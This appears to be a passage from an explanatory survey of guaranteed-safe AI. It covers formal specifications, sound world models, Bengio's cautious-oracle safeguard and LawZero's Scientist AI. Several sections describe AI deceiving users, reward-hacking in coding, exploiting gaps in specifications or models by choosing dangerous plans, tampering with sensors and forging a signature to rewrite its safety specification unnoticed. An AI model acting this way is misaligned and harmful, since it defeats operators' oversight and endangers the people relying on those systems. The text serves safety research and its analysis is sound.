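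This was a return to an older belief. In about 2012 Dalrymple had written that he wasn't worried about AI, because he expected advanced minds to be drawn naturally towards worthwhile values. The program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, persuaded him that a system could develop dangerous strategic abilities without any wisdom. He developed his plan for guaranteed-safe AI while he held that view.

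Dalrymple changed his mind again because language models learn differently. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned from scratch by playing against itself, whereas a language model learns from a vast amount of human writing before anyone trains it to pursue goals. Dalrymple thinks the most efficient route to strategic ability turned out to involve learning almost every human concept, including moral ones, and making those concepts more coherent. He accepts that good values might take billions of bits to specify, so that training from scratch would almost never find them. But human writing already contains that information, and developers only have to direct the model to the right parts of it.

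He also thought he had seen models go from merely reflecting people's values to grasping the concept behind them, somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They still made moral mistakes, but he compared them to a student who understands differentiation and still gets exam questions wrong. Such a student makes different mistakes from one who doesn't understand it, and improves much faster with practice. Training methods also seemed to matter. Opus 4.5, which was trained more on feedback from AI, struck him as closer to robust goodness than OpenAI's o3, which was trained more on rewards that a program could check. He concluded that giving AIs a larger part in improving themselves would probably make them better.

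Dalrymple also cited emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. He inferred that models have a general concept of good and bad, so the effects of narrow training in good behaviour could spread just as widely. The later experiments with ethical advice fit this idea. But the same effect can magnify a developer's mistake, and stronger models are more vulnerable to it, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans.

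Dalrymple's explanation of why minds should converge is more speculative. He argues that minds in different possible worlds could settle on a common policy without communicating, much as two people separated in a city might both go to the main station. These minds could not coerce one another, so the policy would have to benefit all of them. He identifies goodness with the policy of the largest coalition of such minds. One reader called the theory a "promissory note" because Dalrymple had not yet shown that the coalition was well defined or that its policy would be good for people in the near term. The claims about language models could be true even if this theory is wrong.

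Much of the case is based on personal experience. Dalrymple said he had regained confidence by talking to language models about the question. He thought existing benchmarks measured the relevant quality badly, but that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience could get a good sense of a new model in about two hours.

Alfour distrusted this kind of evidence. He argued that people adapt to whatever they spend time with, and that models amplify some of their users' traits. As models improve, their failures become harder to notice, so a user who no longer finds any deception may have reached the limit of what they can detect. As with the tests, a good AI and a skilled deceiver could both win over an experienced user, so the user's conviction is weak evidence of which one it is. Dalrymple conceded that his route to the belief would make some people suspicious, and that he would have stayed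 away from language models if his own judgement had been all that mattered. He wanted some people to remain uninfluenced by them.

Dalrymple and Alfour both acknowledged that current models often deceive their users. Dalrymple attributed this to reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which he said had rewarded cheating, and to the hostile instructions that many applications give their models. He expected a more truthful underlying tendency to prevail as AIs improved themselves. Alfour replied that this was a bet against what anyone could currently observe. Even if Dalrymple is right about the cause, the problem may not go away by itself, because reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities is expanding rapidly, according to Kutasov and colleagues.

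They also disagreed about whether goodness is a natural abstraction. Alfour argued that if it were a natural concept like the integral in calculus, people would by now have an agreed definition and standard solutions to whole classes of moral problems. Dalrymple answered that mathematicians had found the area of a circle many centuries before they formalised the integral. He added that physicists still can't reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, yet nobody concludes that there are no laws of physics.

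Alfour raised a more practical objection, that most people with a convincing sense of morality would still be terrible rulers and that there was no meaningful evidence of what Claude would do with more power. Dalrymple agreed that a single all-powerful AI would be bad, but expected many AIs with none far ahead of the rest. That doesn't answer the point about evidence, because all of Dalrymple's observations come from what Carlsmith would call safe inputs.

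In an interview with David "davidad" Dalrymple, tutor vals suggested that even a real basin might have hidden ways out, and that pausing AI development would reduce the risk under almost any theory. Dalrymple thought it was too late to pause, because the methods behind reasoning models were already public and close to giving people dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. He thought the world therefore needed good AIs to build defences.

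Dalrymple would not let AI agents work on critical systems such as the grid without formal verification. He distinguished between learning what goodness is, acting on it by default, and acting on it even when someone is trying to corrupt the system, and he said that current models did not do the last. He would trust them to "have their heart in the right place" but not to avoid mistakes. He was still working on formal verification, partly to remove the remaining deceptions and fabrications.

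### What is left of the premise

The evidence doesn't support the premise if it means that no AI's behaviour could ever justify trust. The effects of some alignment training extend well beyond the situations it covers, and researchers have begun to look inside networks for signs that a model recognises a test. A clean test record would become much stronger evidence if they learned to measure r reliably or to build tests that an AI could not tell from deployment, and neither has been shown to be impossible.

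The premise that AI behaviour cannot be trusted is much stronger as a claim about the present. Nobody can yet use test results to show that an advanced AI fails rarely enough to act unchecked where one mistake could be catastrophic. Dalrymple's optimistic figure of 5 to 8% doesn't change this, because it is a personal judgement about the whole course of AI development rather than a measured failure rate.

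Guaranteed-safe AI depends only on this weaker claim. An operator can want the AI's proposals checked without believing that the AI is hostile or that it will fail at any particular level of Martin's scale. The claim is weakest for everyday uses where mistakes are frequent enough to measure and easy enough to correct, because a long record of good behaviour there can justify considerable trust.

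## Whether safety can be written as a formal specification

Guaranteed-safe AI also depends on people being able to state formally what they mean by safety. The main obstacle is the intent-specification gap, the difference between what people mean and what their formal statement requires. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of someone asking for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that appears more than once. A programmer can specify either reading formally and prove that a program follows it, but no proof can show which one the person wanted. Lahiri concludes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

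If the output is a list of numbers, the user can check it by looking at it. Checking is much harder when the specification is meant to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

### Three specifications of rising difficulty

"No login without valid credentials" can already be specified formally. Dalrymple and colleagues count it among the useful early applications that don't need a complex specification. Engineers have to define what a login is, which credentials belong to which account and when they expire. They can then require every session to begin with a matching, unexpired credential. These definitions refer only to the computer's own records, so a security engineer can check them. But the owner presumably wants to keep intruders out, and the specification would still allow a thief to log in with a stolen password.

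"The drone never enters this volume of air" is also short. It means that the drone's position x(t) must be outside the forbidden volume V at every time t during the flight. Engineers have to give V in coordinates, decide whether the drone's position includes its propellers, and allow for sensor errors. If the satellite reading can be off by five metres and the propellers reach half a metre from the centre, the measured position has to stay at least 5.5 metres from V. A surveyor can check the coordinates and an aviation engineer can check the margins, but neither can tell from the formula whether V is the right volume. If the aim is to protect children in a playground, the rule still allows the drone to drop its cargo on them from just outside V.

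"This advice harms nobody" is far harder to specify. Suppose an AI advises a patient to have an operation that kills one patient in a hundred and gives the others ten more years of life. If the patient dies, somebody has to decide whether the advice was harmful or just unlucky. In a 2026 thesis for ARIA, Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. On a grid, doing nothing could mean keeping the existing controls. For the patient, it depends on what they would have done without the advice, and they might have asked a surgeon who would have recommended the same operation.

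Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a specification forbidding harmful advice needs a very detailed world model, because the effects of advice depend on so many facts. People also disagree about what counts as harm, and no profession can check a whole definition of it, though a doctor can check one part and a lawyer another. Developers could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. Ammann, who defends the guaranteed-safe approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that formally specifying safety for a chatbot seems intractable.

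### Why optimisation makes small errors matter

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Dalrymple and colleagues apply it to specifications, arguing that a simple stand-in for harm may match people's judgement well in ordinary situations but fail badly once a powerful system optimises for it.

Suppose the grid's specification limits line temperatures and frequency but doesn't mention spare capacity, which the grid needs in case a power station fails. Human operators have always kept some, so nobody notices the omission. The operator then asks the AI for the cheapest settings that meet the specification. Spare capacity costs money, so the cheapest settings include none, and the next power station to fail causes a blackout. This can happen even if the AI isn't hostile, as long as it is good at cutting costs.

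Other omissions have nothing to do with cost and matter mainly if an AI goes looking for them. Suppose one in a million of the settings that pass would cause a blackout. An operator who picks among them at random runs a one-in-a-million risk. A hostile AI that examines N of them at random will find at least one harmful one with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ,

which is about 95% for three million settings. The specification is equally accurate in both cases.

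Dalrymple and colleagues reduce this pressure by requiring safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely. An AI that earns more reward for ever cooler lines always has a reason to push further, but an AI that only has to keep a line below 100°C has no reason to go on once the line is below that limit. This helps with the safety specification itself, but it doesn't remove the pressure that comes from the instruction to cut costs or from an AI that wants to do damage.

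### How proponents try to narrow the gap

Ammann's main reply is that the specification only has to define which conditions the system must never enter, not encode human values. Engineers can allow for uncertainty by forbidding more than necessary. If they aren't sure whether a line fails at 100°C or 110°C, they can forbid anything above 90°C. This works well when they are uncertain about a variable they have included, but it doesn't help with one they forgot, and no temperature limit, however strict, would have restored the grid's spare capacity.

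Ammann also keeps safety separate from performance, as in reach-avoid certificates, which require a system to reach a goal and avoid danger. The safety specification can then stay short, and people who disagree about what the grid should optimise can still agree that it must not catch fire. A mistake in the performance goal will usually waste money without breaking a safety limit, but pursuing performance also drives the system towards any gap in those limits.

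Another reply is to specify the whole system instead of each component. Nobody can formally define which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, so a car's vision software can't be completely specified. Engineers can still require that the car never hit a pedestrian, which they can express in positions and speeds. This approach is convincing for machines whose failures are physical, but much less useful for a chatbot, whose failures affect users' lives in ways that positions and speeds don't capture.

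Finally, AI could help people find the gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise specifications and generate cases on which two candidate specifications differ. Lahiri describes a working example, TiCoder, in which a language model writes several versions of a program, looks for inputs that give different outputs and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, where a person can usually recognise the right answer. A year of simulated events on a grid would be harder to judge, and a deceptive AI could leave out the cases that mattered most.

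Ammann also contrasts a specification that outsiders can inspect with constitutional AI, where it is unclear how the written principles affect what the model does.

### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Dalrymple once made a much bolder claim about what a limited specification could achieve. Writing as davidad in 2022, he proposed the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, the idea that a limited set of prohibitions could be enough for existential safety, meaning that humanity avoids extinction and comparable catastrophes. ("Deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions.)

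The exact statement concerns trajectories, which are courses of events over a finite period in the world model. According to the hypothesis, there is a set of features that people can understand, each of which gives every trajectory a value of zero or less, such that:

1. people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable if all the features are near zero; and
2. technology within scientific reach can, with high probability, bring all of them to zero.

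A value of zero means that nothing has violated the prohibition, and a more negative value means a worse violation. If F is the event that all the features are near zero, then

P(safety) ≥ P(safety | F) × P(F).

If there is a 99% chance that the world complies with the prohibitions, and a 99% chance of existential safety if it does, then the overall chance of existential safety is at least 98%. Each extra prohibition makes safety more likely if the world complies, but also makes compliance harder.

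Dalrymple was optimistic because of work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on formalising boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* reports that he thought protecting boundaries could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

Some catastrophes cross no boundary. People might willingly hand one decision after another to AI systems until they could no longer take them back. They might also find AI companions so appealing that they stopped having children, and humanity would die out. Boundaries alone therefore don't meet the first condition. More prohibitions could deal with these two cases, but someone has to think of each case in advance. One commenter on the hypothesis argued that no finite list would ensure existential safety and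 that following one could lead to a dystopia. The two examples support only the weaker claim that this particular list is insufficient.

The second condition is also more demanding than it looks, because the features describe what happens in the whole world. It isn't enough for the AI to behave well if somebody else releases a pathogen, and preventing that could take surveillance and enforcement that themselves cross many boundaries. Dalrymple made a partial exception for an initial period, when the AI would be building planetary-scale infrastructure and only the effects of its own actions would count. He also wanted the specification to go beyond prohibitions and secure some minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living.

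He compared the proposal to the law, where increasingly formal definitions of wrongdoing have helped to reduce it. The comparison is only partly fair, because a court can consider what legislators meant when a case arises that they didn't foresee, whereas a verifier applies the specification as written.

The hypothesis only asserts that a suitable list exists, so the failure of one list can't refute it. The best support would be a list for which people had tried hard to find a catastrophe it allowed and failed, but nobody has produced such a list. A grid operator doesn't need the hypothesis to be true, because limits for a single grid don't have to secure the future of humanity. In 2024 Dalrymple marked the draft containing the hypothesis as largely outdated and referred readers to his programme at ARIA, which works on one field of application at a time.

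### Errors in real specifications

Verified software is a useful test of how well experts write specifications, since its requirements are much simpler than "harm nobody". *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified programs that coordinate work across several computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols themselves and found none. The 16 bugs were in the specifications, the supporting tools and the unverified code that connected each program to the rest of the computer.

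The specification for IronFleet, one of the three, didn't guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once. A bank transfer could therefore go through twice even if the proof had no errors. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, lecture notes on the research, warns that a specification may guarantee too little or too much. Ammann's thesis draws a similar lesson for AI, arguing that as machines take over the proofs, the trusted base "concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit with particular care.

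People can miss errors even in very short specifications. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats, but it didn't require the result to include every shared element. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", even though a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated check found the omission by altering correct outputs and testing whether the specification rejected them.

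AI often writes weak specifications of this kind. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures by a small model trained to write verified programs and traced 60 of them to specifications weaker than the correct ones. Many of these programs passed verification on their own. This is more dangerous than a failed proof because the operator sees a success. *MutDafny* (2025) looks for such weaknesses by introducing small mistakes into a verified program. If the program still passes, the specification may be too weak, though a person has to decide whether the difference matters.

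More careful review helps but doesn't remove the problem. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, built a test for AI programmers from 43 software projects and manually reviewed every specification. They also let AI agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program violated it. The audit found 38 defective specifications in nine of the projects, most of them identified by AI agents. Some contradicted each other, and others omitted a necessary condition on the inputs. However, this kind of audit can only detect specifications that demand too much. It misses those that demand too little, because they are easy to satisfy, and in a safety specification that error is more dangerous.

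*Specula* (2026) used AI to write formal specifications for 48 existing systems and exposed 249 bugs, 207 of them new. One, in the database MongoDB, could delete the wrong data. Developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs reported to them. AI can therefore write specifications that capture important requirements of real software. But a specification can find a bug by getting a single requirement right, while a safety guarantee depends on getting all the important ones right. And when a specification raises a false alarm about a bug, the developer loses only some time.

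Writing specifications can be useful even when it finds no serious bugs. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that the verification effort found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities but exposed missing safety annotations and incorrect documentation. Engineers had to state exact requirements where they had previously been vague.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even a specification with no gaps needs a threshold for acceptable risk, and engineers can't derive one from the facts about a grid. Definition 3.1 requires the specification to encode society's risk criteria, ideally chosen by collective deliberation. No accepted criteria exist for AI, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), and developers have set their own. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) finds that AI systems often ignore the preferences of the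 people they affect or give those people no way to express them.

ARIA has treated this as a research problem in its own right. In October 2024 it called for proposals, offering £3.4 million for work that included ways for the public to deliberate about specifications and for groups with conflicting preferences to bargain. It later funded six teams.

The call also proposed adapting the risk curves used in nuclear energy and aviation. Such a curve gives, for each number of deaths N, the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. For example, a country might accept a blackout that kills 100 or more people at most once in 10,000 years. That is about 88 million hours, so an operator who verifies the grid's settings hour by hour would need to prove that the chance of such a blackout in that hour is below about one in 88 million.

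People will disagree about where the curve should lie. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls disagreement over how AI should behave fundamentally unsolvable, but notes that many institutions use voting as an acceptable way to manage it. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper supported by ARIA, studies how a group could decide which options to permit. Each person rates the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. The paper gives three reasons to reject an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better one is available.

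One of their rules lets a group of objectors block an option if

objectors / people who accept it > share of options that the objectors do not all prefer to it.

Suppose 80 people out of 100 accept a plan for cutting off power during shortages and 20 object. The ratio of objectors to accepters is 0.25, so the 20 can block the plan if they all prefer more than three-quarters of the options to it. The rule therefore protects minorities most when a plan is among the worst options for them. If more people object than accept, the ratio is above 1 and they can always block the plan.

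Simple majority approval offers no such protection. Dong and colleagues applied it to real data and found cases where it permitted at least one option that a minority should have been able to block. This happened in 50 of 319 cases about AI answers to ethical questions, and in 37 of 60 cases about allocating donated kidneys. Their analysis assumes that people report their preferences truthfully, but objectors might gain by exaggerating.

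Some decisions may need everyone's consent. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) presents a method that asks each party only whether a proposed mixture of options is acceptable. It either finds a mixture that all of them accept or proves that none exists. For example, if two towns each insist on keeping their power in at least 60% of shortages and the grid can supply only one of them at a time, no mixture is acceptable to both. The operator then has to find a new option, such as installing batteries, because negotiating further over the existing ones can't succeed. In the worst case, the number of questions grows at least in proportion to the number of parties, so the operator of a national grid would have to consult representatives.

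These methods all combine people's judgements about options that somebody has already described. If the engineers who prepare the options forget about spare capacity, every voter may consent to a grid that fails when a single power station does.

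## Whether the world can be modelled well enough for proofs to hold

Even if the engineers remember spare capacity and the public approves the specification, the proof will be about a mathematical description of the grid. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that such descriptions are too rough to support strong guarantees about physical systems. It is one of the two critiques that Ammann took most seriously in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

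Dickson's main example is the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to show that bugs in its software wouldn't make it fail. That guarantee didn't cover the physical process of landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions had failed, and programming accounted for only about a fifth of the risk.

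A proof applies to symbols, and nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Even with such rules, Dickson argues, a prediction would need accurate data about the starting state, which are often the hardest part to get. When researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Proofs about software are also weak evidence that similar proofs are possible for physical machines, because a program follows rules that people wrote, while a worn transistor may not. Dickson adds that a proof that a drone can't crash would be very valuable, so if such proofs were practical, they should already exist. Their absence is good evidence that they have been hard to produce so far, but weaker evidence that they will still be hard to produce once AI does much of the work.

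### Soundness instead of precision

Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but replies that the model has to be sound, not precise. For example, a model can correctly imply that a temperature will stay below 50°C even if nobody knows whether it will be 20°C or 45°C.

A sound overapproximation is a model that may allow more behaviours than the real system has but omits none that it has. Let R be the set of all courses of events that could really happen, M the set that the model allows, and S the set that the specification accepts. The verifier proves that M lies inside S. If R also lies inside M, then

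R ⊆ M ⊆ S,

and the real system is safe. The proof establishes only the second step. The evidence for the first has to come from science and measurement.

Soundness also deals with much of the objection about starting states. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. But a sound model can start from a range of possible states. The certificate for the power line put the chance of overheating at no more than 1% for a line that started at 80°C. If the operator knows only that the line starts no hotter than 90°C, the same certificate gives a weaker but still valid limit of 10%.

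Engineers sometimes can't assign probabilities to what they don't know, which is called Knightian uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way. The model includes everything people might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier checks that the specification holds in every case. For example, a model of a power grid could allow customers to switch on any combination of appliances. This keeps the model readable, whereas a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to a general AI.

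### What caution costs

A model in which anything can happen is sound, but almost nothing can be proved safe with it. Suppose a power line can carry 1,000 megawatts and unexpected surges never add more than 100. An operator who knew this could schedule 900 megawatts. If the engineers can only rule out surges above 300, their model is still sound, but the verifier will reject any schedule above 700. If they can't rule out a surge of 1,000, the operator can't use the line at all.

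The range of possibilities also tends to widen over time. If it doubles every ten minutes, it is 64 times as wide after an hour. Fresh measurements narrow it again, which is another reason to verify the grid's settings for only a short period at a time. Ammann therefore recommends the approach for well-understood fields that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It is less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do.

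*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a program can block every forbidden output of a language model and pass every permissible one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. No such algorithm exists for some precisely written policies, such as a ban on programs that would run for ever. Under those policies, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The theorem doesn't show how often this would happen in practice, so such a guard could still be useful.

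Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, doubts that the world can be modelled well enough. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that people could build sound models tight enough to certify anything interesting, and reasonably asked for a demonstration. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that a real guarantee would make runtime monitors pointless, but this overlooks their role in detecting a wrong model.

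Another reader asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. One suggestion was to assume that no message shorter than a certain number of bits can manipulate a person, and to limit the AI to messages shorter than that. But nobody knows what the number should be. The model is unsound if the number is too high, and a very low number would prevent the AI from telling people much at all.

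Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally for optimism on the grounds that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only if the world were predictable enough to model. This shows that useful models can exist, but not that people can write them down and audit them. Such an AI would also have an easier task than the verifier, because it would need to predict the outcome of only one plan, while the verifier must bound the harm from every plan it approves.

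### Screening DNA

Dalrymple and colleagues give screening DNA orders as an example, in which an AI would have to show that the risk of each sequence being used harmfully was below a conservative limit. Dickson answers that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people requires simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

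Ammann proposes a much narrower question, which is whether any protein encoded in a genetic sequence could help a virus enter human cells. A virus has to enter cells to infect someone, so if a screening program can show that none of the proteins could help it do so, nobody has to predict symptoms or simulate a body. The model overapproximates by treating everything that might enter a cell as dangerous.

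This is a good answer to the demand for a full simulation, but it doesn't show that the test would be sound. A prediction of how two proteins interact also comes from a model, and someone would have to bound its errors. The test also covers only infection, whereas the specification that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch includes toxic substances, which can harm people without infecting them. Ammann accepts that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

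Ammann notes that the test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, and that a broad test for binding to human cells would flag many useful drugs. Ammann proposes developing antibodies against the flagged proteins and refusing to make a sequence only if no antibody can work against its protein. This would permit more medicines, but somebody would then have to show that the antibodies work and that doctors could get them to patients in time.

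In a comment on Ammann's reply, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, suggested avoiding the biological question by having a biosafety board approve a list of safe sequences. The proof would then only have to show that the synthesis machine makes nothing else, which is much easier because it concerns the machine instead of the human body. But researchers who want a new sequence would have to wait for approval, and the guarantee would depend on the board's judgement, so it is most convincing for sequences that people already understand.

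### How errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for a model that may be wrong. Suppose a proof shows that a policy is safe for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy should then be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.0001, this probability is 0.905 after 1,000 steps and 0.368 after 10,000. With one step every five minutes, 1,000 steps take about three and a half days and 10,000 take about five weeks. Keeping the probability at 99% for five weeks would require an ε of about one in a million. These probabilities are lower limits, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm.

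The formula assumes that the limit on ε holds at every step, given that the model has been right so far. If engineers know only the overall chance of an error at each step, they have to add the chances. Over 10,000 steps, this gives 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 as the upper limit on the chance of any error, so it provides no guarantee.

A more serious problem is that ε depends on how the AI chooses its plans. Suppose 10,000 plans pass the verifier, but the model is wrong about 10 of them and they are actually dangerous. An AI that picks a plan at random will pick a dangerous one 0.1% of the time. If it is w times as likely to pick any given dangerous plan as any given safe one, the chance becomes

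10w / (10w + 9,990).

This is about 9% when w is 100 and 50% when w is 1,000. An AI that always favours the dangerous plans will pick one every time.

An AI that is only trying to cut costs can still choose plans that rely on the model's errors, just as it can exploit gaps in a specification. For example, if the model underestimates how quickly one type of power line heats up, the AI may overload those lines. The operator could require ε to cover the worst plan the AI might choose, but a very small ε would then be almost as hard to justify as the claim that the model is sound.

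Omohundro points out that every branch of engineering already simplifies the world enough to build things that work. But the engineers who tested the rules for building bridges wanted their bridges to stand, and an adversary could look for a design that follows every rule and still has a fatal weakness. Omohundro accepts that protecting against physical attacks will require models of the device and the attacker that go beyond today's common practice.

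### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

A verifier could keep a probability distribution over many theories of the world, rather than rely on one model, and judge each action by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out when this gives a valid limit on harm. They compare the method to a committee on which one unknown member has the right theory. Even if most members are wrong, the committee's highest estimate of harm is at least as high as the right member's.

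The theories aren't all equally plausible, so the method weighs them by Bayes' rule. After each observation, a theory's probability is proportional to its previous probability times the probability it gave to that observation. Suppose the grid operator considers three theories about a transformer:

| Theory | Probability at the start | Probability after some data | Chance that the proposed settings cause a blackout |
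|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Worn | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| Failing | 10% | 1% | 60% |

The average chance of a blackout, weighted by each theory's current probability, is about 1.1%. The cautious limit is 60% if the third theory still counts as plausible and 5% if it doesn't.

To decide which theories are plausible, the method ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. If α is less than δ times the starting probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

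P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the plausible theories,

at every moment and for every action the AI might propose.

Suppose the operator wants δ to be 5%. Any of the three theories could be true, so the operator has to use the lowest starting probability, 10%. This means α must be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The failing-transformer theory has 1% of the total, so it remains plausible and the limit is 60%. The verifier will reject the settings until further data push that theory below about 0.5%.

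The proof works like the power line certificate. Let W be 1 divided by the current probability of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues show that W never rises in expectation. If the transformer is failing, W starts at 10, and it would reach 200 if the theory's probability fell to 0.5%. The chance of that ever happening is at most 10/200, or 5%, so the true theory has at least a 95% chance of never being dropped.

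This holds even if the AI's own actions affect the data. When the data are independent samples from an unchanging process, a simpler rule eventually works, which is to use the theory with the highest product of current probability and predicted chance of harm. But the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough.

Both results assume that the true theory is on the list and starts with a probability above zero. This is like the requirement that a sound model include everything that can really happen. If every theory on the list omits the same kind of fault, even the most pessimistic one may be too optimistic. The results also assume that the system can calculate the probabilities correctly, which is usually impossible to do exactly for rich theories.

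The method can protect against an AI that tampers with its sensors. While a sensor works, the theory that harm has occurred and the theory that the sensor has recorded harm make the same predictions, so they can't be distinguished using data. If α is small enough, both will probably remain plausible. The verifier can then block the first attempt at tampering, if tampering is harmful under the true theory.

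Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simple game in which an AI chose among ten options and an explosion ended the game if the reward from its choice was too high. At the most cautious settings, with α close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a safeguard that used the average prediction, and neither was consistently better.

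The paper left several problems open, including how to limit overcaution, how to find the most cautious plausible theory quickly, and how to stop an AI from exploiting errors in a neural network that estimates risk. The last problem raises the problem of ε again, because an AI that can search for plans can also search for those whose risk the network underestimates.

### Bengio's project in 2025 and 2026

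Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero is developing a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. It could also estimate the harm from another AI's proposals and block the dangerous ones.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that such a safeguard can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI. Bengio accepts in his proposal that the safeguard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees, which makes it unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system at all. The paper's objection is weaker against designs in which the AI must supply a proof, because a simple program can check a proof it could not have found. A safeguard that only predicts harm lacks this advantage,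 because it has to understand the AI's plan well enough to judge it.

By mid-2026 the project had a more detailed safety argument. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives probabilities for statements about the world. Its training data would record most texts as claims that somebody made, so that it would learn to explain the claims instead of imitating the people who made them. Training would never reward it for the effects of its predictions.

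Their main theorem concerns the risk that training nevertheless produces a predictor that hides danger in a coordinated way:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because sustained deception requires many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. Both claims still need evidence from a working system. The paper sets out requirements for turning texts into records of claims, but gives no finished algorithm.

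The theorem addresses deception more than ignorance. It guarantees safety relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, which may differ from the truth. If the data contain no sign that a type of transformer can fail, an honest predictor may call a dangerous plan safe. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data will be good enough to reveal the relevant hazards. *AI and World Models* (2026) concludes that an "Engineer AI", which would design things and prove them safe, would depend on a world model as much as a Scientist AI would and so face many of the same difficulties.

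### When an assumption weakens

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses have always existed, because they are in the underlying mathematics and not in anyone's code.

Much of cryptography assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve. Engineers can prove that a program carries out an encryption method exactly as specified, and that proof would remain valid even if someone announced a way to solve those problems. But the program might then protect people less well than they thought, because an attacker might be able to do something the engineers assumed was impossible (in the terms used above, R would not be inside M).

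A guaranteed-safe design could fail in the same way. Suppose the grid's gatekeeper accepts a change to the safety specification only if it carries the operator's digital signature, and the world model assumes that nobody can forge that signature. An AI that learned to forge it could change the specification while every proof remained correct. A runtime monitor might not detect this, because a good forgery passes the same check as a genuine signature.

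The damage in this case may be limited. The two companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. If someone discovers a weakness in an assumption, engineers who have recorded which systems rely on it know what to replace. But an attacker may discover the weakness before the people who maintain the model do.

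## What formal verification has achieved in software and physical control systems

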